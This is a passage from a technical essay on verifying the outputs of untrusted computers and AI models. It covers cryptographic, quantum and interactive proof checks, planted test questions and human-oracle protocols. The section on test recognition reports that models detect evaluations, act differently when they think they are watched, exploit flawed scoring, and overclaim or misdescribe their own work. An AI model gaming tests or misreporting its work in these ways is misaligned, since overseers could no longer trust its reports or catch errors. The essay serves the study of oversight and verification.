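5. On tails, the verifier sends a random selection of bit positions. The machine records in one extra qubit whether the selected bits contain an odd number of 1s. It then measures the input qubits in a way that doesn't reveal which root they held, and reports the result.
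6. The verifier names one of two directions in which to measure the extra qubit, and the machine reports the outcome.

The value y acts as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes data in advance so that its owner can't change the data later without detection. The machine has to send y before the verifier reveals which question it will ask.

The secret matters most in the last two steps. In binary, 2 is 010 and 7 is 111. If the verifier selects the middle bit, both roots have a 1 there, so the extra qubit is 1. If it selects the last bit, the roots differ, and the extra qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. The machine can't determine which case it is in without both roots. The verifier has both, and can combine them with the machine's report from step 5 to work out exactly what state the extra qubit should be in. Whichever measurement direction the verifier then specifies, one outcome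 has a probability of about 85%, and the verifier accepts only that outcome.

An error-free quantum machine therefore always passes on heads and passes about 85% of the time on tails. A classical program that always passes on heads can pass at most 75% of the time on tails, unless it can factor N. If a program did better, anyone running it could save its state after it sent y, ask for a root, and get 2. They could then restore the saved state and ask the tails questions, in both directions and for many selections of bits. Two correct replies about the same selection show whether the two roots agree on it. If each reply is right more than 75% of the time, both are right more than half the time, which is enough to reconstruct the missing root, 7, and so to factor N. Nobody can rewind a quantum machine this way, because the measurement that produces one root destroys the superposition.

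### The trapped-ion experiment

Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues ran the test on a chain of 15 trapped ions at the University of Maryland, using up to 11 qubits and 145 gates (*Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, 2022). When N is large, a classical program's pass rate on heads plus four times its pass rate on tails can't noticeably exceed 4. With N = 15, the ions passed 93.4% of the heads runs and 79.8% of the tails runs, which gives 0.934 + 4 × 0.798 = 4.126, ten standard deviations above the limit.

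In those runs, however, the team left all the measurements to the end, so the machine had not really committed to y before the challenge. Measuring some ions halfway through is difficult because the light they scatter disturbs their neighbors. The team avoided this by splitting the chain and moving part of it about half a millimeter away. They ran the squaring test this way only for N = 8, where the machine scored 4.06, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the limit. With N = 21, which needed the longest calculation and was measured only at the end, the machine scored 3.66 and failed.

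The team also discarded every run in which y did not have two roots. For N = 15, they kept 2,361 of 6,000 heads runs. Even with a perfect machine, they would have discarded about half, because only the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 7 share their square modulo 15 with another input.

A second version of the test, which gave better results, uses *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Zhu and colleagues ran four instances of this version with measurements partway through, and all four beat the classical limit by more than six standard deviations.

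The experiment shows that the procedure works on real hardware. It doesn't show that the ions did anything a classical computer couldn't, since 15 is easy to factor. The team estimated that demonstrating quantum advantage would take about 1,600 qubits.

### Mahadev's protocol

Passing this test shows that a machine can do something quantum, but its answers to other questions might still be wrong. Daniel Gottesman asked in 2004 whether a classical verifier could check those answers too. Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) proved that it can. A classical computer can interactively check, in polynomial time, the answer to any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can settle in polynomial time. The proof assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors. It couldn't rely on factoring being hard instead, because a large quantum computer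 could solve that problem.

The protocol builds on an older way of checking quantum answers. The verifier translates its question into a formula for the energy of a set of qubits, chosen so that a low-energy state exists if the answer is yes and doesn't exist if the answer is no. A verifier with a trustworthy measuring device could ask for the state and estimate its energy, using only two kinds of measurement on each qubit, called standard and Hadamard. A classical verifier has no such device, so Mahadev's protocol forces the untrusted machine to act as one:

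1. The verifier secretly decides which measurement it wants for each qubit.
2. For each qubit it sends a function and keeps the trapdoor. If it wants a Hadamard measurement, the function has two inputs for every output, like x² mod N. If it wants a standard one, each output has a single input. The machine can't tell the two kinds of function apart.
3. The machine prepares its state, applies the functions, and sends back the outputs as a commitment.
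4. The verifier tosses a coin. On one side, it asks for an input that matches each output, and checks the replies.
5. On the other side, it asks for a Hadamard measurement of everything. For qubits where it wanted a standard measurement, it ignores the reply and reads the result from the commitment with the trapdoor. For the rest, it uses the trapdoor to find both inputs and decode the reply.

Mahadev showed that a machine that always passes the check in step 4 must give results in step 5 that no efficient computation can distinguish from honest measurements of some quantum state. The machine can't tailor its replies to the measurement the verifier has chosen, because the verifier keeps that choice secret.

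With the original protocol, the verifier doesn't need a quantum computer, but the verifier's work still grows with the length of the quantum computation. *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (Bartusek, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work to the time needed to read the input, plus an amount that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The result requires the further assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible and resists quantum attack.

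Both the squaring test and Mahadev's protocol work because their tasks have exact mathematical definitions. Quantum mechanics fixes the probability of every outcome, and a verifier with the trapdoor can calculate what an honest machine would report. Most requests to an AI system have no such definition.

### Choosing the answer first

The verifier can still use a secret with an AI system, but only on questions it makes up itself. It picks an answer, derives a question from it, and mixes this *planted question* in with its real ones. The cube root of 5 modulo 33 was a planted question. The verifier could also differentiate a formula and ask for the integral, or break one line of a working program and ask what is wrong. The producer has to work in the harder direction, so the verifier can set questions that it couldn't have answered itself.

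Websites have used the same trick since about 2000 to keep out automated visitors. A program picks random letters, shows the visitor a distorted picture of them, and asks the visitor to type them. Like Diffie's challenger, the program can check the answer because it chose the letters, even though it couldn't have read them from the picture. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford, who named these tests CAPTCHAs, thought it would be useful even if the tests failed, since a program that passed them would have solved a hard problem in AI.

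Programs now pass CAPTCHAs. In 2024, Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported solving 100% of the image challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA v2 with an adapted version of a freely available image-recognition model. Earlier attacks had solved about 70%. A CAPTCHA is useless once machines can answer it, because its purpose is to tell machines from people. Planted questions don't have this weakness, because the verifier hopes the producer can answer them and is checking whether it did.

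An early version of reCAPTCHA was closer to what an AI verifier needs. It showed visitors two distorted words, at least one of them from a scanned book. The program had the correct answer for only one of them. If a visitor typed the known word correctly, the program gave some weight to their reading of the unknown one.

Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed a scheme of this kind in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001). Projects at the time split large searches among volunteers' home computers, and some volunteers claimed credit for work they hadn't done. Suppose a volunteer has to compute a one-way function f on a million inputs and report any interesting results. The organizer secretly picks ten of those inputs, computes f on each, sends the volunteer the ten results, and asks which inputs produce them. Since f is hard to reverse, the volunteer can only find those inputs by doing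 the search. A volunteer who does half the work has about a one in 1,024 chance of finding all ten. A volunteer who knew there were ten could stop after finding the last one, so Golle and Mironov also mixed in fake results that none of the volunteer's inputs would produce.

### How many planted questions are enough

The same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose that the producer cheats on a fraction c of all questions and can't tell which ones are planted. It gets through a single planted question without cheating with probability 1 − c. If its choices are independent, it gets through k of them with probability (1 − c)^k. The verifier therefore catches it at least once with probability

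1 − (1 − c)^k

If the producer cheats on 5% of questions and the verifier plants 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

| Share of questions with cheating | 20 planted | 60 planted | 300 planted | 3,000 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 3% |

If the producer answers a small fraction c of questions wrongly, the verifier needs about 3/c planted questions for a 95% chance of catching it. This number doesn't depend on how many real questions there are, so 60 planted questions work as well among a million real ones as among a thousand. That is convenient for detecting general sloppiness. But catching a producer that lies once in 100,000 questions with the same probability would take about 300,000 planted questions, and a single well-timed lie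 may be enough to do harm.

The formula also assumes that honest producers make no mistakes. An honest model that gets 3% of questions wrong has an 84% chance of missing at least one out of 60. So the verifier can't treat one wrong answer as proof of cheating and has to compare error rates instead, which takes more questions and gives a less definite result.

### When the producer can recognize the tests

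The calculation holds only if the producer can't tell planted questions from real ones. If it can, it can answer the planted ones honestly and cheat on the rest, and the verifier will never catch it, however many questions it plants. Mahadev's protocol rules this out by assuming that the producer can't solve a hard mathematical problem, which it would have to do to tell the two kinds of function apart. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule it out by design in a network of rented computers that run AI models and check one another's runs. Requests to run a model and requests to check a run arrive in identical message formats, so that a worker can't save its effort for the jobs that count. This is fairly easy to arrange when both jobs consist of running the same model, but writing a test question that looks like a real user's is much harder.

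Researchers have measured how well current models distinguish tests from real conversations. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 where the model was working as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 12 models, newer tests and more varied real conversations. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always had the highest score.

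A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the check. Suppose that a producer cheats only on the 5% of real questions that look most real to it, and that its ratings of how real the planted and real questions look follow bell curves of equal width. If it tells the two apart with an AUROC of 0.76, 60 planted questions catch it about 22% of the time, down from 95% if it couldn't tell them apart at all. At 0.89, they catch it about 2% of the time. A careful verifier could write planted questions that are harder to spot than ordinary benchmarks, so these numbers probably understate how often a well-made scheme would catch cheating.

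Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which they could not check. The models' verdicts varied with the transcript's author, and every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model could likewise recognize planted questions by their style if they all come from one generator.

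There is direct evidence that some models act on the belief that they are being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of three families of staged scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was in a test, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures for its successor, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three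 other recent models. cheema complains that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

The direction of the effect varies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behavior more common, and adding awareness made it rarer. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. In the tests, agents ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during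 a long task. Telling the model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, while telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. peralice tested models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit with what Hsu and Arnesen found. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

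One remedy is to build the tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the last reply, and having a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labeled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of this simulated traffic, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. That is a great improvement, though similar rates don't prove that a model could never learn to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

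But this gives up the verifier's secret, because real users' questions don't come with answers. OpenAI instead has another model grade the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehavior. A traditional benchmark has known answers but questions that look artificial, whereas this method gives the verifier realistic questions without answers it can be sure of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the method's forecasts can also be far off. One kind of misbehavior, called calculator hacking, is when the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The paper predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the graders later found 35.2 per 100,000 in real use. The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI notes that a million conversations are unlikely to include a failure that happens once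 in ten million, and the detection formula puts the chance at about 10%.

### When the secret wears out

An RSA key can serve for years because, as far as anyone knows, seeing many valid signatures doesn't help a forger find the secret. In the squaring test, y changes with every run, so repeated runs don't help a cheat. Planted questions stop being useful sooner, because if the verifier publishes them or visibly reacts to a wrong answer, the producer learns which questions were planted and can look out for them next time.

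Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, put numbers on this kind of wear. Their scheme is for people who rent computing power to run an open AI model, which anyone may download, and who worry that the provider will quietly run a smaller and cheaper one. They considered sending the provider some benchmark questions, but a dishonest provider could recognize these and use the right model only for them. So they designed a check that accompanies every query:

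1. A platform that both sides use gives the user a secret of 48 bits. The provider gets only an encoded version of it.
2. The provider runs the model on the user's prompt. It combines the encoded secret with the model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally, and returns a short summary of the combination along with the text.
3. The user works out from the prompt and the secret what the summary ought to decode to, and accepts if it comes close enough.

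The platform trains the encoding and decoding networks to work well only on hidden states from the right model. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. It wrongly rejects an honest provider on fewer than 5% of queries and wrongly accepts a smaller model on fewer than 3%. A user who sends 30 independent queries and looks at the share that pass can bring both error rates below one in 100,000.

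The secret is essential because, in a version without one, an attacker who ran no model at all could find a summary that passed 99.9% of the time. But a provider that collects enough honest summaries under the same secret can train a small add-on that makes a cheap model imitate them. With Llama-2-13B, the imitations succeeded less than 50% of the time for up to 400 prompts. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, this held for up to 600 or 800 prompts, depending on which model the provider substituted. Sun and colleagues therefore switch to a new secret after every 400 to 600 queries.

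Frequent changes make a different attack possible. The provider can pose as a user, collect secrets and their encoded versions, and train a network to decode them. The attack recovered nothing with 10,000 pairs, but with 200,000 it recovered 12% to 40% of new secrets exactly, depending on the model, and with a million it recovered 60% to 92%. Sun and colleagues propose that the platform retrain the whole system once it has used 200,000 secrets, or about 80 to 120 million queries. This is practical because retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor. But their cutoff is a 50% success rate for the attack, and a user might not be happy with a secret that the provider has a 40% chance of knowing.

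In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues object that SVIP needs a trusted intermediary, separate training for every model, and constant renewal of secrets. They prefer to check randomly sampled parts of the computation itself. SVIP's security also has a weaker basis than RSA's, because it rests on how well particular attacks did in experiments, while RSA's rests on a problem that mathematicians have studied for decades. Even when SVIP works perfectly, it shows only that the right model ran, and the model's answer may still be wrong.

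### From planted questions to real ones

The planted questions are useful to the user of an AI system only if the producer's honesty on them is evidence about its honesty on the other questions. The formula assumes this by using the same c for both kinds of question.

For some tasks, a verifier can plant questions that look exactly like the ones it needs answered. It can multiply two primes of any size, for example, to make a factoring problem whose answer it already knows. But nobody can choose the answer first when the question is whether a plan is safe or whether a long program has any security hole. A verifier can plant a hole and see whether the producer reports it, but it can't plant kinds of holes it hasn't thought of, and it can't as easily plant a large program that certainly has none. Even a producer that can't recognize planted questions can exploit this by recognizing questions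 that no one could have planted and cheating on those.

peralice's tests of Fable 5.2 give some reason to worry. The model hardly ever cheated in most of the environments with an obvious temptation, and its average over the whole benchmark was about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. peralice at first suspected that the few reported cases were errors by the grading program. On closer reading, they turned out to be real. The model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Overall, it seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5, although it did much better on the obvious temptations. This is a small study of one model, but a verifier who had relied on those temptations would have thought Fable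 5.2 considerably more honest than it was.

If an expert can check the answers to real questions, the verifier doesn't need to plant test questions. It can let the producer answer everything first, then pick some of the real questions at random and pay the expert to check those answers thoroughly. The producer can't tell in advance which answers will be checked, because the verifier hasn't chosen them yet. The same detection formula applies, but k is now the number of answers the expert checks. If an expert charges $500 per answer, 60 checks cost $30,000 and have about a 95% chance of catching a producer that cheats on 5% of questions, as long as the expert can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

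## Checking correctness by random questioning

Random spot checks will almost certainly miss a single wrong entry among a million. For some computations, a verifier can instead ask a random question whose correct reply depends on every entry in the answer, which gives it a good chance of detecting even one error.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a simple check of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The producer claims their product is C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 is 8.

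The verifier doesn't multiply A by B. It picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, and multiplies A by the result. It then multiplies C by r and compares the two. If C is right, they always match. For the false C, there are four possible cases:

| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | match |
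| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | mismatch |

The check exposes the error half the time, and it does at least as well for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has a nonzero entry, say in column j. In that entry's row, the mismatch is the entry times the j-th number in r, plus terms that don't involve that number. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two choices for the j-th number, 0 or 1, can make the total zero.

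The soundness error is therefore at most 1/2 per round. A false C passes 40 independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Each round takes about 3n² operations, so for matrices with 10,000 rows, 40 rounds take about 12 billion operations, compared with a trillion for textbook multiplication. The verifier could also get the same error bound in one round by picking the numbers in r from a range of 2⁴⁰ values, but it would have to handle longer numbers.

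The verifier must draw a new r for each round, and the producer must fix C before seeing any r. A producer that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any values in the second column of C without being caught. Repeating the check reduces the risk of an unlucky draw, but not other risks, such as a bug in the verifier's program.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' check, the producer sends only one message. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied longer exchanges in 1985 and called them interactive proofs. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices, while the producer can have unlimited computing power. Completeness and soundness need to hold only with high probability.

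Kolli and Anand note that the verifier's error rates can start out quite high. It only needs to accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time, because repeating the exchange and taking the majority result shrinks both kinds of error exponentially.

The verifier needs randomness. Gozon and Tian (2026) point out in *Self-Proving LLMs*, their notes on an MIT lecture, that a producer could predict every question from a verifier that had none. The producer could then write the whole conversation in advance and send it as one message, which would be an ordinary certificate.

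With coins, the verifier can check claims that have no obvious certificate, such as that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. Nobody has to rule out every renumbering:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the numbering of that graph's points at random and sends the result to the producer.
3. The producer says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

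Suppose the first graph is a chain of four points and the second has one point joined to the other three. The verifier picks one at random, shuffles the numbers on its points, and sends the result, a graph with lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. No point in it has three lines, so the producer can tell that it came from the chain. If both graphs were chains, the shuffled graph would be equally likely to come from either, and the producer could only guess. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore survives k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

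The coin serves the same purpose as the trapdoor in the quantum test. A producer with enough computing power can find the trapdoor by factoring N. But if the graphs are isomorphic, it cannot compute the result of the coin flip, because the shuffled graph contains no information about it. The test therefore has *statistical soundness*, meaning that it is sound even against a producer with unlimited computing power. Every reply is also evidence about the claim itself, unlike the reply to a planted question.

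### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a far more general technique called the sum-check protocol. It lets a verifier check a sum with too many terms to add up directly.

One use is checking a count of the ways to make a logical formula true. If each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial over all four settings of x and y gives the count, 3. The polynomial also has values at numbers such as x = 5, which have no logical meaning, and the verifier uses these values to catch false claims.

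Suppose the producer claims that the count is 4. Both sides work modulo a prime, here 101.

1. The producer has to give an expression in x for the sum over both values of y. The true expression is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the producer has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier confirms that total and picks a random x, say 5. The producer's expression gives 11, so the producer now has to defend the claim that the sum over y, with x set to 5, is 11. It is really 6.
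3. The producer has to give an expression in y for the polynomial at x = 5. The true one is 5 − 4y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The producer sends 5 + y, whose values add up to 11.
4. The verifier confirms that total too and picks a random y, say 10. The producer's expression gives 15. The verifier now evaluates the original polynomial at x = 5 and y = 10 and gets 5 + 10 − 50 = −35, which is 66 modulo 101. It rejects the claim.

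If the claim is false, the producer must send a false expression, whose straight line crosses the correct one at most once. The producer therefore goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point in one of the two rounds, which has a probability of less than 2%. With n variables, expressions of degree at most d and a prime p, the soundness error is at most nd/p, and the verifier can make this as small as needed by using a larger prime.

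A formula with 50 variables has over a quadrillion settings, but the conversation takes only 50 rounds. If the count is zero, the formula is never true, so the protocol can prove that something never happens. In principle it could prove that one of Christiano's neural networks has no bad inputs, whether or not a short certificate exists. But an honest producer using this method would have to add up a number of terms that grows exponentially with the size of the network's input.

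Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs can't go further, because a computer with polynomial memory could search every possible conversation and work out the producer's best replies. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE.

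Gozon and Tian say informally that the theorem suggests language models shouldn't hallucinate, since people should be able to verify their answers. They give two reasons why models still hallucinate. The theorem guarantees that an honest producer exists but doesn't show how to train one, and the proofs consist of polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text that models learn from.

The producer's workload is a further obstacle. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed it with *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which an honest producer needs only polynomial time and the verifier much less. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and with the computation's depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The proofs therefore save the most work on computations that can run largely in parallel.

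### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as the producer. They call a model *self-proving* if, on typical questions, it usually convinces a fixed verifier that its answer is right.

The test problem was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 30 and 21, it is 3. A producer can prove this by supplying the multipliers −2 and 3, because −2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 21 must also divide −2 × 30 + 3 × 21, so none can be larger than 3.

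Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.7 million parameters, using numbers up to 10,000. They trained it first on answers alone, then on transcripts of an honest producer convincing the verifier, and finally on transcripts that also spelled out intermediate steps.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Accepted transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
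| Accepted transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

After the second kind of training, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof about 38% of the time. The intermediate steps reduced this to about 2%. Learning to prove answers made the model slightly less accurate, but users no longer have to rely on its average accuracy, because the verifier checks each answer.

Soundness is a property of the verifier, which people write by hand and analyze mathematically, so it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. It holds for every question and every producer, including one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. A badly trained model fails to prove many of its answers, but its chance of getting a false one accepted still can't exceed the soundness error δ. If the verifier accepts a share 1 − ε of the model's answers, then at least a share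 1 − ε − δ of all its answers are correct.

Training on transcripts requires an honest producer to generate them. Without one, a model can practice against a copy of the verifier and learn from the conversations that end in acceptance, but it has to succeed occasionally at first to have anything to learn from. Amit and colleagues also proved that training on transcripts works under mathematical conditions where the number of training steps grows with the square of the length of the producer's messages. Real neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than the proof is.

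The experiment is still an easy test. The two multipliers are an ordinary certificate, which the verifier can check exactly and without randomness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can learn proofs that need many rounds of questions. Someone also has to write a new verifier for each kind of problem. Gozon and Tian give "What should I say to my professor" as a question too ambiguous to write a verifier for.

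### When the verifier is also a model

If nobody can write a verifier by hand, a model could be trained to do the job. Hammond and Adam-Day tried this on two tasks in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), using labeled examples to train a weaker model to question a stronger one.

The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. When the verifier could exchange several messages with a single producer, it learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. It did not improve when the producer sent only one message, or when there were two producers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mostly to the task. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other, but it can't ask when the producer sends only one message, and this strategy is harder to learn with two producers.

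The second task was to judge whether a Python program met a description in English. For each programming problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the producer and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. Every form of conversation made the verifier modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two best forms, open-ended questioning of one producer and of two producers that couldn't communicate with each other, improved accuracy by about 11%. But a change to the training procedure also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so it is hard to say how much of the original gain came from the questioning.

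The main guarantee lost is soundness against every producer. A test-set score measures how often the verifier was right about those programs when it faced the producer it had trained with. Another producer might find arguments that fool it. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a valid proof system corresponds to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and minimizes its worst-case error. But ordinary training minimizes the average error on a limited set of examples and is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

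Repetition is also less useful, because asking again doesn't help with a program that the verifier consistently gets wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted those that the verifier misjudged every time. Questioning made such programs rarer in most setups but didn't eliminate them.

Hammond and Adam-Day say that their methods lack the theoretical strength of interactive proofs in cryptography and shouldn't be taken to guarantee safety. They also warn that the training partly rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), ordinary language models question each other and decline to answer when the exchange goes badly. The paper also acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't apply to its method.

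A human verifier has similar limitations. An earlier model of people questioning AI systems assumed that the person checks every reply properly and that the rounds of questioning are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds on that model but drops both assumptions, and it separately limits the damage when either one fails.

### When the computation asks a person

Another approach keeps an exact verifier and lets it query people only for the parts that need judgment. To check whether an AI-written contract is sound, a program could split it into passages, have a lawyer judge each one, and combine the verdicts. Theorists treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

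Shamir's theorem doesn't cover such computations. In the sum-check example, the verifier caught the lie by evaluating "x or y" at x = 5 and y = 10, which it could do because it had a formula. There is no formula for a lawyer's judgment, so the verifier can't evaluate it at values other than true and false. Proof techniques that work with any oracle are said to *relativize*, and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any interactive proof relevant to AI safety.

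Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no technique of this kind can work for every computation. Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions to determine whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result, so a verifier that skips even one question can accept a wrong result.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, get around the impossibility by restricting either the computation or the oracle.

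Their first restriction is that the computation must be *robust*. It is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition allows for the way that one change alters the questions after it. The most economical protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The producer runs the whole computation, consulting the oracle as needed, and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a commitment to this list, in the form of a short hash.
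2. It proves, using an established cryptographic protocol by Joe Kilian, that it knows a list which matches the commitment and leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the list at random, and the producer reveals the questions and answers there. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares.

If at most a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the output is still right because the computation is robust. If more are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 14%. For ε = 5%, the verifier asks the lawyer 40 questions, whether the computation asked a thousand or a million. Repeating the check five times independently, for a total of 200 questions, brings the chance of missing every false answer below one in 25,000.

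This is the same calculation as for planted questions, except that rare lies can no longer do harm, because under the robustness assumption so few lies can't change the output.

The protocol is only computationally sound, because a producer that could break the hash could change its list after committing to it. Chen and colleagues also give statistically sound versions, which need more questions and more rounds. In the table, these versions have a soundness error of 2^(−σ), and d is the number of stages the questions fall into when some depend on earlier answers.

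| What the protocol assumes | Soundness | Approximate number of oracle queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, all questions fixed in advance | Statistical | σ/ε |
| Robust computation, questions in d stages | Statistical | σd/ε |
| Robust computation, either kind | Computational | 1/ε |
| Oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 |

In the statistical versions, the verifier's other work grows with the total number of oracle questions, so these versions save the lawyer's time more than the computer's.

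The last row is their second setting, in which the computation can be arbitrarily fragile but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The producer commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks for the value of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to check whether the values are consistent. If any answer is false, the oracle's output and the producer's claimed answer can agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

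A person can't answer a query at a random point of a polynomial, so this setting suits databases better than human judgment. A standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts may have to read the whole database to answer one query.

### What robustness assumes about human error

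Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This protects against occasional mistakes but not shared ones. The protocol proves that the output follows from what the oracle would say, so if most lawyers overlook the same kind of loophole, it will certify a contract that contains one, no matter how many lawyers we ask.

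Some important tasks aren't robust even if every person is reliable. Chen and colleagues' motivating example is a contract, in which they say every passage has to be correct. If one of 10,000 passages is bad, the verdict on that passage decides whether the contract passes, and forty random checks would have only a 0.4% chance of finding it. Asking five lawyers about each passage doesn't make the task robust either, because changing three of the 50,000 answers is enough to reverse the outcome. By contrast, estimating whether most passages are clearly written could easily be robust.

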